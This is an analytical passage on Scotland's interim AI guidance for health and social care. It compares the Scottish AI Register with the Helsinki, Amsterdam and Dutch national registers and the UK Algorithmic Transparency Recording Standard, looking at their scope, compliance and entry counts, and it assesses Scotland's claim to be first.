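On 17 August 2026, the heads of health boards, councils and the partnerships that run local care services were sent separate advice, *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace, 2026). Christine McLaughlin is chief executive of NHS Scotland, Nicola Dickie works for the councils' body COSLA, and Martyn Wallace is chief digital officer of the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government.

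The guidance encourages every organisation to give a multidisciplinary group clear responsibility for the risks and benefits of AI, though an existing group can take this on. Managers should document risks and keep reassessing them from the first proposal until the system is retired. They should also involve trade unions as early as possible. AI should support professional judgement rather than replace it.

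The most immediate concern is AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Some GP practices and social work teams in several councils already use them. McLaughlin and colleagues remind organisations that a scribe with additional capabilities may legally count as a medical device, and that they need to agree with the supplier on who is liable for what.

The letter does not require registration. McLaughlin and colleagues call transparency "essential to maintaining public trust", but they mention neither the Register nor the Playbook, even in an annex listing the laws, principles and guidance that organisations must take into account. The Service Manual's instruction to record systems may still apply to health boards, but a board could follow every recommendation in the letter without learning about that instruction or the Register.

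This was a missed opportunity, particularly for councils. The government says the Verity House Agreement prevents it from ordering them to register, but COSLA had signed this national advice on AI. The signatories could have recommended a register entry for every scribe in use without making it compulsory. They may still do so in the full framework for health and social care, which the government has promised by 2027.

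## How the Register compares with Amsterdam, Helsinki and the UK standard

Helsinki and Amsterdam launched the first public AI registers together in September 2020, with help from Saidot, which later built the Scottish AI Register. Amsterdam's has since become part of a national register. UK departments instead use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a standard form for publishing information about algorithmic tools. Officials in Edinburgh, Amsterdam and London who want to try the same system therefore face different rules on whether and when to publish information about it.

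### From two city registers to a national one

Shortly after the Helsinki and Amsterdam registers launched, the philosopher Floridi counted five systems on Helsinki's and three on Amsterdam's (*Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*). Entries covered how the city used each system, what data trained it, how staff had assessed bias and risk, and what role people played. They also named the department and person responsible, and readers could send feedback. Scotland's entries have much the same headings.

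The first systems on the Helsinki and Amsterdam registers were mostly modest. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reported that Helsinki had listed chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about pregnancy, health and parking. Amsterdam's three tools checked parking, sorted residents' complaints about public spaces, and ranked reports of illegal holiday lets for investigation.

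Helsinki still runs its own register. On the City of Helsinki's *Get to know AI Register*, residents can read quick overviews or more detailed information and leave comments. In the city's *Artificial intelligence register lets you see how Helsinki is augmenting services*, officials describe the register as constantly updated and covering all the AI systems the city currently uses. A reliable current total is hard to find. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) still counted five entries a year after the launch.

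Amsterdam merged its register into the Dutch national register on 1 January 2025, which cut the city's costs and gave the public a single place to search. According to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026), more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 algorithms by April 2026, and the interior ministry wanted 1,600 by the end of the year. The article dates Amsterdam's register to 2019, but reports from the launch put it in 2020.

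The Dutch national Algorithm Register had 1,424 entries in March 2026, about twenty times as many per head as Scotland's register. But the Dutch register covers all kinds of algorithms, including many that few people would call AI. Its entries range from a payroll platform to a tool that helps officials process visa applications.

The quality of the entries is less impressive. Of the ten most recently changed in March 2026, seven had an empty impact assessment field. Officials had classed one of the seven, a system for checking people's registered addresses, as "impactful". Ten entries are too few to judge the whole register, but the government also had doubts, and in 2025 it asked its audit service to test how complete and accurate the entries were. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, examined the ten largest municipalities, including Amsterdam, and concluded that they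 gave the public too little information about their algorithms. It also requested their impact assessments, and eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for a decision.

### What registers can and cannot do

Floridi made the case for city registers in 2020. He thought they would help people see AI as an ordinary utility, governed like other city services. He also thought other cities could copy the model and learn from each other which systems worked, for what and for whom. He expected officials to behave better if the public could see what they were doing: "It does not matter whether anyone actually will check the registers." But he doubted that openness alone would create trust. He wanted people to take part before a city deployed a system, and their feedback to have "real teeth".

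Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, replied that this was premature. Registration was voluntary, and neither city had listed any system used in welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The Amsterdam register also covered only the city's own systems, so it included an experiment that monitored the distance between people in crowds but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same places.

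Cath and Jansen called excessive praise for such limited measures "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that make people feel safe without protecting them. They also noticed that Amsterdam had removed two entries from its list in 2021 without a clear explanation. Their deeper objection was that having a register takes the use of AI for granted. People can read about a system after officials have decided to use it, but the more important question may be whether to use it at all.

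They were right about the gaps but went too far in calling the entries largely uncontentious. A tool that helps decide whose home the city investigates for illegal letting is a form of law enforcement. The blank fields in the Dutch register count against Floridi's hope that the mere possibility of scrutiny would be enough, because officials left them blank even though anyone can read the entries.

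Several of the criticisms apply to Scotland. Councils can still choose whether to register, and the Scottish AI Alliance's accounts of the Register do not mention Police Scotland. The Register is also meant to build public trust in AI, a purpose that Cath and Jansen distrusted.

The complaint about low-stakes entries applies less to Scotland, since one of the Register's first two entries was SCRA's proposed tool for spotting child sexual exploitation. But SCRA has since turned to administrative tools. If the Register's other entries are similar, it contains more information about sensitive proposals than about sensitive systems in use.

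Scotland has a better answer than the two cities had in 2020 to the objection that registers come too late, because it asks for entries on systems still under consideration. This is close to what Floridi wanted, but the published procedure does not require a body to answer comments, or to wait for any before it goes ahead.

### How the UK standard works

The ATRS form has two tiers, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template*. The first is a short summary for the general public. The second gives specialists technical detail, such as which datasets the developers used for training and testing. Scotland's entries have a similar split.

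The rules on what to publish are in the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). A tool needs a record if it meets either of two conditions:

- it has a significant influence on a decision-making process that affects the public
- it interacts directly with the public.

Influence includes scoring or sorting cases for a human who makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid publishing a record just by leaving that decision to a person. A chatbot on a government website needs a record, but a civil servant's occasional use of Copilot to summarise a meeting does not. A text-recognition tool needs no record when a department uses it to digitise old documents for an archive, but it does when the department uses it on paper application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances.

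The tool must also have reached at least the pilot stage, though departments may publish a record earlier. When they stop using a tool, they must mark its record as retired, a step that Scotland's procedure does not state explicitly.

The exemptions follow freedom of information law. Officials publish whatever they would release if someone requested the full record. If a detail would threaten security or help people cheat the system, they can describe it more broadly or leave it out. They can withhold the whole record only in rare cases, such as when they cannot confirm that the tool exists. Dutch officials take a similar approach. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, public bodies may have to withhold some or all of an algorithm that selects people for fraud checks, but they must be able to justify doing so.

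Freedom of information law also lets officials refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. The Scottish Government did so in 2025 when asked to list its AI tools. The ATRS has no such exemption, because the work is limited to one record per tool.

### From voluntary to required

The UK Government published the standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and made it mandatory for departments on 6 February 2024. It began the roll-out in March 2024, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and published the detailed scope that December. However, the Scottish Government wrote in December 2025 that the standard had become mandatory in January 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, also dates the change to 2025. Both may be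 referring to a later stage of the roll-out.

As in Scotland, the requirement is an instruction rather than a law. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, said the government enforces this "policy mandate" through spending controls: a team that wants money for a tool within the scope must first commit to publishing a record. The official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), is softer. It requires teams with the more important spending requests to explain how they will comply, but answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. Officials must still raise the subject when a team asks for money, whereas the Scottish Government has described no such check for its Register.

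Publication was slow at first. The Government Digital Service had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, so the first two and a half years had produced about six. In January 2025 the total was 33, only 18 of them from central government, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025). Those 18 amounted to about one for each of the 17 departments in the first phase, almost a year after the standard became mandatory.

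In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, warned that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. Officials agreed that departments should publish more, and the committee asked for an update on compliance within six months. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, had already pointed out in UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI* that departments interpret the scope for themselves, which could lead to confusion and failures to disclose.

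The pace then improved, and the total reached 125 by April 2026. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated and probably later count, found 136 records from 73 public bodies. No body had more than six, not even the Department for Work and Pensions, which seems low for a department that pays benefits to millions of people.

The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* exaggerates when it describes the records published by the end of 2025 as a "full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Departments had to cover only the tools they had identified by March 2025, and the target left out their agencies. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, from the Australian research centre ADM+S, says that many high-risk systems found by British campaigners were still missing.

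The main features of the four schemes are as follows.

| | Scottish AI Register | Helsinki | Dutch national register (includes Amsterdam) | UK standard (ATRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Scottish Government | City of Helsinki | Interior ministry | Government Digital Service |
| Covers | AI that public bodies use, test or are considering, except centrally delivered tools | AI the city uses | Algorithms across government, including many that are not AI | Tools in pilot or live use that influence decisions or interact with the public |
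| Compulsory? | Ministerial instruction, clearest for core government | Voluntary (2021) | No general legal duty (September 2025) | Government policy for departments and many agencies, not law (February 2026) |
| Entries | 20+ (March 2026) | 5 (2021) | 1,424 (March 2026) | 136 (undated, probably 2026) |
| Source of count | Scottish AI Alliance | Cath and Jansen | Algorithm Register | Tesseract Academy |
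| Public response | Comments on entries | Feedback through the register | Amsterdam's original register took feedback (2020) | Feedback form for the website as a whole |

### One tool under both schemes

SCRA registered its proposed tool for flagging signs of exploitation in written reports when it was still only investigating the idea, which shows how much the rules differ.

The ATRS does not bind SCRA, which is a Scottish body. But suppose that Cafcass, which advises family courts in England on children's welfare, wanted a similar tool. Cafcass is an arm's-length body with a front-line service, so it should fall within the mandatory scope. The tool would meet the first condition because it would influence decisions about children, even though a person made them. But Cafcass would not have to publish anything until it began a pilot. If the project stopped before then, as SCRA's probably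 did, the public might never hear of it.

The ATRS can be stricter than the Register for tools already in use. It decides which tools need a record by their effect on people, while the Scottish Government excludes AI that is "centrally delivered", whatever its effect. If the Scottish Government supplied all its agencies with a tool for ranking benefit claims, a literal reading of that phrase would keep the tool off the Register, but a UK department using the same tool would need a record for it.

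The ATRS probably covers fewer administrative tools than the Scottish and Dutch registers do. SCRA refers readers to the Register for the redaction tool it is exploring, and the Dutch register has an entry for a similar one. Under the ATRS, a redaction tool would probably need no record unless its mistakes could affect a decision about someone. A tool that helps to write witness statements is harder to classify, because the wording of a statement could influence a hearing.

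Neither scheme would have required a hospital to register Mia, the breast cancer tool that NHS Grampian piloted. The UK policy names software that helps diagnose patients from X-rays as an example of a tool in scope, but its list of organisations does not include hospital trusts. Police forces in England and Wales are also outside the requirement. The standard is only recommended for hospitals and police, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request lists only two police records.

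### Which scheme covers people in Scotland

Which scheme applies depends on who runs the service, not where the user lives. A person in Glasgow who claims Universal Credit deals with the Department for Work and Pensions, so any algorithm in that process belongs in the ATRS. If the same person claims Adult Disability Payment, Social Security Scotland, a Scottish Government agency, makes the decision, so the place to look is the Scottish AI Register. Under the UK policy, effects on people count "irrespective of their nationality or geographical location", so a department cannot leave out a tool just because the people it affects are in Scotland.

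The Scottish Government has called the ATRS "UK-wide", which is misleading because UK officials say devolved governments decide how the work applies in their own areas. Scottish bodies may publish records voluntarily, but none appears in the organisation filter on *Algorithmic transparency records*, the UK Government's search page, although the Welsh Government does. That filter is incomplete, since it omits the Money and Pensions Service, which has five records. Readers can also search by region for tools used in Scotland, but they still have to know to check two websites.

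### Was Scotland first in the world?

In March 2026 Richard Lochhead, the Scottish minister for business and employment, wrote that Scotland had become "the first country in the world" to mandate an AI register for the public sector. The claim had broadened since the announcement in 2024. That April, MFMac's *Scotland’s mandatory public sector AI register* (2024) said only that Scotland would be the first country in the UK to do so.

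The Netherlands does not disprove Lochhead's claim. In 2023 the Scottish AI Alliance expected the Dutch register to become mandatory from 2025. The Dutch government had promised in July 2023 to register at least its high-risk algorithms by then, as finance ministers recalled in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). But that was a promise to parliament rather than a law. On 9 September 2025, state secretary E. van Marum wrote in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that a legal duty was not yet appropriate. Van Marum preferred to develop standards that independent auditors could check against, and reported that departments had agreed to register their high-risk AI by the end of the year.

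The United States is a much bigger problem for the claim. ADM+S describes federal agencies' duty to register their AI systems publicly as binding, and that duty predates the Scottish AI Register. President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020, more than three years before Scotland's mandate. It required agencies to compile an annual inventory of their current and planned AI uses and to publish it as far as practicable, but it excluded defence and national security systems.

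The UK Government also acted before Scotland, by about seven weeks, when it issued a similar instruction in February 2024. Lochhead could reply that the American and British rules cover only central government, while Scotland's covers the whole public sector, but his own government's statements about councils contradict that broad reading of the mandate.
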